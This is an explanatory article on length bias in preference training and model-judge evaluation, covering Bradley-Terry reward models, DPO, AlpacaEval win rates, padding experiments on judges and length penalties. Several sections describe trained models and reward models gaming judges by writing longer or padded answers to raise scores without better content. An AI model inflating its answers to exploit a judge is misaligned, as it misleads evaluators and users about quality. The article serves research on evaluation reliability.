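# Length-controlled evaluation and the reliability of model judges

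## How preference training, model judges and win rates work

Length-controlled evaluation is a set of methods for comparing language models without letting the length of their answers decide the result. It is needed because of how developers build and test chat assistants. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a large body of text and then on example conversations. Most then take pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and adjust the model to produce answers more like the marked ones. This stage is called preference optimisation. To find out whether it worked, they often have a second language model, the model judge, read the new model's answer to each question beside an older model's and pick one. The new model's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer.

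Preference training and win rates both rely on choices between two texts, and longer texts tend to win. A model can therefore raise its win rate by writing more, whether or not the extra text is useful.

### From choices to a reward

Developers collect comparisons because most people can say which of two answers they like better, while far fewer can write a very good one. The comparisons don't have to come from paid annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three collections: WebGPT, where people chose between long answers to open questions; Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum were treated as choices; and RLCD, where a program generated a good and a bad reply on purpose.

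A reward model turns these choices into a number. It reads a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ summed over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The data record which answer won but not why, so any feature that tends to accompany winning can raise the score.

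In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the language model to raise the scores. The objective also penalises the language model, with a weight $\beta$, for drifting from its starting point, because a reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data.

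### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible model is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the two models: it equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the question. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so that extra term (which nobody can afford to compute) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise on the pairs themselves:

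$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which stays fixed and is normally a copy from just before preference training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The fraction inside $g$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the first step the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $g$ for the chosen answer rises relative to $g$ for the rejected one. Because $g$ measures change from the reference model, a chosen answer does not lower the loss just because it was already likely.

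The smaller the constant $\beta$, the further the model has to move from its reference to fit the data. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The formula then predicts a 67% preference for the chosen answer with $\beta = 0.5$, but only 53% with $\beta = 0.1$, so the model has to move much further to fit the same choice. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, and Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

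DPO's loss has no explicit term for length. Many of its successors add one, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses length bias as one of the model properties by which it classifies them. The simplest addition is a length penalty, which grows with each extra token.

### Asking a model to judge

The prompt for a model judge can be simple. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a template that supplies a news article and two summaries, asks which summary is better, and tells the judge to answer "Summary 0" or "Summary 1" without giving reasons. Other versions allow a tie, or separate a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. A judge can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or grade it against a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. The wording of the prompt matters. A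 widely used scoring prompt in the same survey lists "level of details" among the qualities to rate, along with accuracy and relevance, so a judge that favours the longer answer under that prompt is partly following its instructions.

In pairwise judging, a model's verdict can depend on which answer it sees first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having one model answer each question twice, then showing each pair of very similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8%. Both judges have long been superseded, and near-identical answers make the test a harsh one, but the results explain why it is now standard to control for order. An evaluator can run every comparison in both orders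 and count a win only when the two verdicts agree. Randomising the order instead requires only one verdict per comparison. Individual verdicts may still depend on position, but over hundreds of questions each side gets the advantage about equally often.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, shows how verdicts become a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the set-up. There are 805 fixed instructions. The model under test answers each one, and so does a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo sees the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage:

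$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of model $m$ and baseline $b$ to instruction $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability. The baseline against itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 70% into 30%. Since $f$ is a probability, a win rate of 60% can describe 483 clear wins and 322 clear losses, or 805 faint leanings in the same direction. The number alone does not distinguish them.

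Model judges are attractive because they are cheap and fast. A full run takes under three minutes and costs less than ten dollars, according to AlpacaEval's documentation, whereas the project paid its human annotators about $300 per thousand comparisons. Sampling error is also small. On the benchmark's first version, which used an older baseline, a model with a 41.2% win rate had a standard error of 1.7 points.

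### How a slight preference for length grows

The training data mildly favors longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers in one collection of human choices averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones about 940. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used dialogue data in which chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

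Training magnifies this gap. When Park and colleagues ran DPO on data with that gap of four tokens, the resulting model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers still. When Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT with a reward model and PPO, average length rose from 100 tokens to 230. They traced much of the increase to the reward model, whose scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. The reward model had learned little from most pairs, on which its predictions stayed close to chance. Where its predictions were confident, rightly or wrongly, they tended to favour the longer answer. It picked the human favourite 61.5% of the time, not far above the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer. Optimising such a score quickly lengthens answers, and nothing in the score limits the increase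 to the few extra tokens the annotators liked.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) also describes how annotators' preference for detail passes through the reward model to the finished assistant. If that assistant then serves as a judge, the preference carries over into its judgments. Dubois and colleagues report, for example, that when AlpacaEval's baseline model was asked for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When it was asked to be concise while keeping all necessary information, its win rate fell to 22.9%. The model's knowledge was the same throughout. Some of the difference may be deserved, since a terse answer can leave out something useful, but a score that can move 41 points because of one sentence in the prompt is a poor guide to which of two models is better.

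Longer answers are sometimes better, which makes length bias hard to correct. Someone who asks how to replace a bicycle chain is better off with all eight steps than with three. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which itself proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often have good reason to rate thorough explanations above brief ones, that users sometimes ask for length outright, and that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. Length bias is therefore only the part of the preference for longer answers that their content doesn't justify, and no one can observe that part directly. A correction that removed every advantage of longer answers would penalise useful steps along with padding. This problem affects both length penalties in training and the length-controlled (LC) win rate, a statistical estimate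 of the result had both answers been equally long.

Human annotators also tend to favor longer answers. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, AlpacaEval's annotators preferred the longer one 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the project's GPT-4 judge. A rule that always picks the longest answer matched the majority of annotators on 62.2% of questions, while a single annotator matched the majority of the others on 65.7%. The project's maintainers suspect that this reflects how they recruited and paid crowd workers more than what people want. If they are right, a judge can agree with these annotators and still be wrong about what people want.

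### Reliability, validity and what it takes to certify

A model judge can be unreliable, or it can be reliable without being valid. It is unreliable if its verdict flips when the two answers change places. If it picks the longer answer every time, in either order, its verdicts are repeatable but may have little to do with helpfulness. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too many is reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of weight.

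A judge that always picks the longest answer is perfectly consistent but often disagrees with people. In AlpacaEval's comparison of judges, this rule has a variance of zero and a bias of 37.8, the percentage of questions on which its usual verdict differs from the usual human one. The GPT-4 judge had a variance of 14.6 and a bias of 28.4. People were the least consistent in that group, with a variance of 34.3, and had a bias of zero only because the definition makes human choice the standard. When Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to a judge's prompt, its consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that this need not mean greater accuracy. Gu and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to include agreement with human judgment, which makes it easy to mistake a consistent judge for a correct one.

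Certifying a model requires a claim stated in advance, a threshold for the evidence, and a known chance that the procedure will pass a model that should fail. For example, the claim might be that the judge prefers a model to the baseline more than 55% of the time on questions like AlpacaEval's, with a 5% chance allowed of passing a model for which this is false. If each of the 805 verdicts is a plain win or loss and the questions are a fair sample, the model needs an observed win rate of about 58% to pass under a standard statistical test.

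That certificate would cover only the judge's preferences. To claim that people prefer a model's answers, an evaluator needs to know how often the judge errs and in which direction, which requires a sample of answers that people have graded too. Adding more questions shrinks the sampling error but does not reduce a constant bias towards longer answers. A claim about safety needs a different judgement, on whether an answer could do harm. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study largely neglects safety, and AlpacaEval's maintainers tell users not to let the benchmark replace human evaluation when deciding whether to release a model.

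## Editing answers to test whether judges reward length

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that keeps choosing them may be responding to their content rather than their length. To try to separate the two, an experimenter can lengthen or shorten an answer without changing its substance and have the judge compare the versions. If the judge consistently prefers one, the edit caused the preference, but it is hard to change an answer's length without also changing its substance.

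Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) used unedited answers in an early study, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They had one small open model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then chose between pairs of answers, judging each pair in both orders, and a split decision counted as a draw. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. But the longer answers may simply have been better, as Saito and colleagues point out.

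They therefore turned to human choices as a standard, using HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant in which people had marked the more helpful of two. Their measure of bias compares the judge's error rate in two situations:

$$P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4's score means it was wrong about 33 percentage points more often when people had preferred the shorter conversation than when they had preferred the longer one. Some of that gap could come from ordinary disagreement between people and the judge. Suppose both pick the longer text 64% of the time but choose independently. The judge is then wrong in 64% of the cases where people chose the shorter text and in 36% of the others, which gives a score of 0.28 even though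 both favor length equally.

Zheng and colleagues had earlier edited answers that consisted of lists by repeating the items. Saito and colleagues report that this fooled GPT-4 less than 10% of the time, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time. The repeated list is clearly not the better answer, so preferring it is an error. But the test covers only obvious repetition, and a judge that rejects this can still be swayed by fluent padding.

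### Separating information from length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes that length wins mostly because longer answers carry more information. It splits the quality that a judge $e$ perceives in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as being correct, consistent and not abusive, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which the paper measures by conditional entropy (roughly, how much the text adds beyond what the question already determines). It normally rises with length. The paper assumes that $D$ and $H$ can be added, although a probability and an entropy have no common unit. The experiments test only whether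 each one changes the win rate in the expected direction.

All the main tests used AlpacaEval's questions, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as writer, baseline and judge. To add length without information, the researchers pasted three copies of each answer together, and the win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. But asking for detail raised the win rate, as Dubois and colleagues had found with their own prompts. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16%. With the same prompt, Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 34.32% to 56.50%.

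This gain may not be bias. Twenty-five people who worked on language models compared the same GPT-4 answers and preferred the prompted ones 66.70% of the time, only 3.5 points less than the judge did. Either the extra material helped or it biased both the people and the judge.

Another experiment in the paper makes the quality prompt look less impressive. The researchers told GPT-4 to keep its answers within a given word range, without asking for better content, and compared these with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

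| Words requested | Average length | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.73% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.34% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.58% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.20% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 66.98% |

Asking for 600 to 800 words did slightly better than asking for detail, relevance and logic. The drop in the last row means the judge did not reward length without limit, and the paper suggests that very long answers lose consistency.

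These five sets of answers became the baselines for AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that matches answers by length before the judge compares them. For example, the judge compares a 650-word answer with the GPT-4 answer from the 600–800 word range. The LC win rate instead corrects the score after the comparison. With lengths matched, the quality prompt's win rate fell from 70.16% to 57.81%, losing more than half of its 20-point advantage. Human raters given the matched pairs put it at 58.88%. The judge's and raters' win rates also differed by no more than about a point for the concise and detailed answers.

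Matching has its own flaws. The ranges are 200 words wide, so a 50-word answer can still be compared with one of 190 words. A model required to write 900 words on a simple question may also write worse than it would without a length requirement, which makes it easier to beat.

### The same padding, different judges

GPT-4 is only one judge, and others react differently. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave padded answers to five models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Llama 3.3-70B from Meta. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the material: a short answer to each of 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was supposed to add no new facts. A fair judge should call every pair a tie. The score is

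$$b = P(\text{judge prefers the longer}) - P(\text{judge prefers the shorter})$$

A judge that always picks the longer answer scores +1, one that always picks the shorter answer scores −1, and one that always declares a tie scores 0.

Tests that only pad answers cannot distinguish a judge that detects filler from one that does not account for completeness. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs, each containing a full answer of about 485 words and a copy cut to about 182. The longer answer is better in these pairs, and Soumik measured how often the judge picked it.

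| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt ($b$) | Padded pairs, elaborate prompt ($b$) | Truncated pairs, plain prompt (share correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. On the truncated pairs, all five nearly always chose the complete answer. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also do well on those pairs, so the truncation result is informative mainly for Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favour the padded answers.

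The elaborate prompt asked judges to reason step by step and score answers on five criteria, including completeness, and was run on each pair in both orders. With this prompt, Claude and GPT-4o also favoured longer answers. Length bias therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so an evaluator who rewrites the prompt needs to measure it again. A judge can agree with people more often and still favour length. On a separate set of questions, the elaborate prompt raised Claude's agreement with human choices from 58% to 69.5%.

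The sample is small, at 50 pairs. A score of −0.12 means six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer, which chance could easily produce unless the judge called most pairs a tie. Llama's +0.44 means 22 more verdicts for the longer answer, which is hard to attribute to chance. The expansion also failed in 16 of the pairs, where the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 a vote for the longer answer was a vote for the original.

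Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges, and on Llama the two were about equal (+0.40 for formatting, +0.44 for length). When the content was the same, the judges' preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators picked the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. In practice, long answers also tend to be heavily formatted, so a judge's preference for formatting can be mistaken for a preference for length, or vice versa.

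Reward models also differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had a model rewrite solutions to school mathematics problems at two to three times their length, keeping the same final answer. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Four newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, including AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Penalizing length in all five models would make most of them less accurate.

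People may like some padding too, so a judge that rewards it may still agree with them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered one feature of an answer at a time and collected both human and model choices. Of the features it tested, length and vagueness produced the largest gaps between model judges and people.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a large audit, seems to contradict these results. It tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and reports a length bias below 0.011 for every one. This figure is the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length on MT-Bench, a set of questions with human votes on pairs of answers. The audit did not edit the answers, so the longer one in a pair could be better or worse, and the real faults of some long answers could offset a judge's preference for padding. A judge could therefore show a correlation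 near zero and still react strongly to padding when content is equal. The figures are also a little surprising, because chance alone would usually produce correlations of 0.01 or 0.02 on 2,391 pairs.

### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge that returned the same verdict on everything would pass any padding test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore test in both directions. A verdict should survive an edit that keeps the meaning and should move under an edit that changes it. They define two quantities for a judge $J$, where $Tx$ is the text $x$ after an edit $T$:

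$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \ \text{ for edits that keep the meaning}$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \ \text{ for edits that change it}$$

A judge that never changes its verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes it after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Both judges are useless, but averaging $S$ and $R$ would give each a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the two numbers separately.

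The researchers applied the test to the narrow task of deciding whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain by removing a "may" or a stated condition. The harmless edits changed formatting, tone or the order of clauses. Three human annotators decided what each edit had done to the claim, and the researchers dropped the edits that had not worked as intended. Seven judges then graded the sentences on a numerical scale. For each judge, the researchers chose a cut-off that kept $S$ at 0.90 or above, so that a judge could not appear sensitive just because its scores were erratic.

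On average, the judges kept their verdict through 94.5% of the harmless edits ($S$ = 0.945) but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim ($R$ = 0.319). They did respond to meaning, since their verdicts changed about six times as often when the claim changed as when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an $R$ of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 0.093. The judges changed their verdict least often when the edit removed a hedge, at 21%. The low $R$ may be partly due to the scale, because a judge can detect a small change and still give the same grade.

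These numbers are for overclaiming in scientific prose, and helpfulness may behave differently. The 0.945 also doesn't cover length. Chen and colleagues had planned two harmless edits that lengthened a sentence, one by padding it and the other by elaborating on something already there, but they had to exclude both because the annotators could not agree that the meaning was unchanged. Phrases such as "as is well known" looked like filler but added a claim that was not in the evidence. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, one annotator still judged that describing something more precisely changed the sentence's claim about it, while the other two almost never did.

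Padding an answer can change its quality as well as its length. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students checked each of 250 padded pairs for lost facts and broken reasoning. This guards against damage to the original answer, but it does less to rule out that the added words improved it, in which case a preference for the longer version would be partly justified.

Chen and colleagues also found that surface features can predict many of the labels researchers use to check judges. They trained simple predictors to guess which answer in a pair was labeled "better" from length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. Random guessing would be right half the time. The predictors matched 55% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62% in RewardBench and its successor RewardBench 2, and 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's designers had tried to prevent this by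 limiting the length of the preferred answers, and as a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. A judge can therefore get a fair part of its agreement score on such a set without considering what the answers say.

### From one judge to a ranking

An edit experiment can establish cause and effect because only one answer changes while the question and judge stay the same. It does so only for the judge, prompt and kind of padding tested. It does not measure how much length distorts a real ranking. That distortion also depends on how often two answers are close enough for length to change the verdict, and on whether some models write longer answers than others.

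To estimate roughly how much length bias affects win rates, suppose a judge has Llama's score of +0.44 on pairs of equal quality, one in five real comparisons is that close, and one model always writes the longer answer. Counting a tie as half a win, that model would win 72% of the close comparisons instead of 50%, which would add 4.4 points to its overall win rate. If the two models wrote equally long answers on average, the bias would add almost nothing.

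*AudioJudge* (2025) found a mostly harmless length bias in models that judge spoken replies. When people had rated two replies as equal, every judge tested tended to favour the longer one. The ranking of the systems still held up, with a correlation above 0.9, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular system benefited from the bias.

Preference training can remove that protection by making one model's answers longer than its rivals'. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. In the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, average length rose from 184 words to 267 and the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 8.33 points. Against baselines of matched length, the gain was 6.96 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, matching length reduced the gain from 4.73 points to 3.20. Most of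 the gain remained in both versions, but changing the baseline also changes the opponent, so the drop in the gain is only a rough estimate of how much length contributed.

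## Training models with and without a length penalty

Changing the training reward measures the contribution of length more directly than matching answers afterwards. An experimenter can reward a model for length alone, or penalize it for length, and compare the result with ordinary training. Singhal and colleagues did both with PPO, using Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model and the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets.

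### Length as the only reward

To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. Answers in the same bin are so close in length that length can explain very little of any gain there. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 at equal length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers started close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

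The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bins contained answers from both models. A second run, with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, kept answers to about 120 tokens and gave a share of 15%.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens:

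$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. The researchers set $L$ at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, all running on OpenAI models, compared each trained model with its starting model on 500 questions per dataset. For a further comparison, the researchers had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest.

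| Win rate against the starting model (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length as the only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 questions, the standard error is about two points, so the panel's results could not distinguish the learned reward model from a token counter. This is a poor result for reward models fitted to tens of thousands of choices.

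The panel was not necessarily judging by length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers gave longer answers than the model trained on length did, but they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length must have changed the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model caused this change. Repetitive filler would take the model far from its usual text, so it may have learned to lengthen answers by adding description instead. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, but the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%.

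### Charging for length in the reward

The length penalty added $(1 - \text{len}(y)/N)\,s$ to the reward, where $N$ is a maximum length and $s$ is the typical spread of recent rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed because the reward never rose. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the penalised model won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. The starting model won 37%, and equal quality would give 50%, so the penalised model kept about half of the gain from standard PPO.

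Rescaling the reward by its recent mean and spread worked better on WebGPT. Answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the win rate against standard PPO was 49%, so the extra hundred tokens apparently had little effect on the panel's judgments. On Stack and RLCD, though, the win rates were only 46% and 41%.

A developer can also try to remove the length bias from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues discarded training pairs until, for any given difference in length, the shorter response won as often as the longer one. On WebGPT, this took the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. It also cut the reward model's accuracy in picking the response humans preferred from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to favour length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

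The researchers also tried a less harmful change to the data. They added pairs in which the reward model had to score even a losing answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. These pairs don't target length, but they give the model something else to learn. The correlation on WebGPT fell to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%.

The most encouraging result came from Stack, using a reward model trained on balanced data. The language model trained with that reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before training, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing the data led to a win rate of only 44% against standard PPO.

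### Deriving a length penalty for DPO

Since DPO has no reward score to reduce, Park and colleagues changed the objective behind it. They subtracted $\alpha$ points for each token, with $|y|$ standing for the number of tokens in answer $y$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model. The best model under this objective has the same form as before, with the charge inside the exponent:

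$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does for DPO, but the lengths stay in:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l)) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

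This loss adds the term $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin between winner and loser in DPO's loss. The term discourages length even though it is positive when the winner is longer. In that case, the winner's length already supplies part of the margin, so training does less to raise the winner's probability.

At the start of training, $g$ is zero for both answers in a pair, so plain DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.5 whichever answer won. With a penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$ and answers of 200 and 150 tokens, the length term is +0.5 if the longer answer won and −0.5 if the shorter one did. The gradient weights are then $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$ and $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, so the pair gets about 1.6 times as much weight if the shorter answer won.

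The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on $\beta$, because the exponent contains $\alpha/\beta$. For a fixed reward, the same penalty on 50 extra tokens multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, when $\beta = 0.5$, and by $e^{-5}$, or less than 0.01, when $\beta = 0.1$. Copying someone else's $\alpha$ without their $\beta$ can therefore have a very different effect.

The penalty per token is also the same for every question. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a hundred extra tokens lower the reward by one point, whether they add useful steps or padding. That is enough to cancel the advantage of an answer preferred 73% of the time.

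### What the penalty achieved

Park and colleagues tested the method on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using a dialogue dataset and a set of human-rated summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, had each one answer 256 prompts, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the ones people had preferred. The penalised models still wrote slightly longer answers than the starting model, but the increase was much smaller than with plain DPO.

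At the same $\beta$, the win rate with the penalty was slightly higher on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, keeping a similar win rate with much shorter ones is a fairly good result.

The larger gains appear at matched length. Penalised models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of plain DPO models with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20 points higher on dialogue and 15 on summaries. Each win rate comes from 256 answers and has a standard error of about three points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. However, the plain models wrote short answers because a high $\beta$ had kept them close to where they started, and they had learned less from the data. A length penalty is therefore a better way to keep answers short than a high $\beta$, but adding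 it to a given DPO run won't necessarily raise the win rate by 20 points.

The penalty also changed the course of training. On dialogue with $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO nearly doubled its answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. The penalised model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the drift. Park and colleagues think that plain DPO quickly exploits length and then fails to learn subtler preferences.

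Park and colleagues also examined the implicit reward, $\beta$ times $g$, which is the score that a DPO-trained model in effect assigns to an answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers the models had written themselves, even for the penalised models. They conclude that the bias appears when the model moves beyond the lengths it saw in training.

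Some of that correlation would probably appear whatever the model had learned. On average, a trained model gives its own words a higher probability than the reference model does. $g$ adds up these differences token by token, so longer answers tend to have a larger total.

### Changing how the loss counts tokens

Several later methods change this sum instead of penalizing each token. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both the 200-token and the 150-token answer. Then $g$ is 4 for the longer answer and 3 for the shorter one, even though the model has not learned to distinguish the two.

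Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, remove the longer answer's lead by sampling. Their method, SamPO, counts the tokens in the shorter answer, draws that many at random from each answer, and adds up only the values for those tokens. In the example, it would use 150 tokens from each answer, and both totals would be 3.

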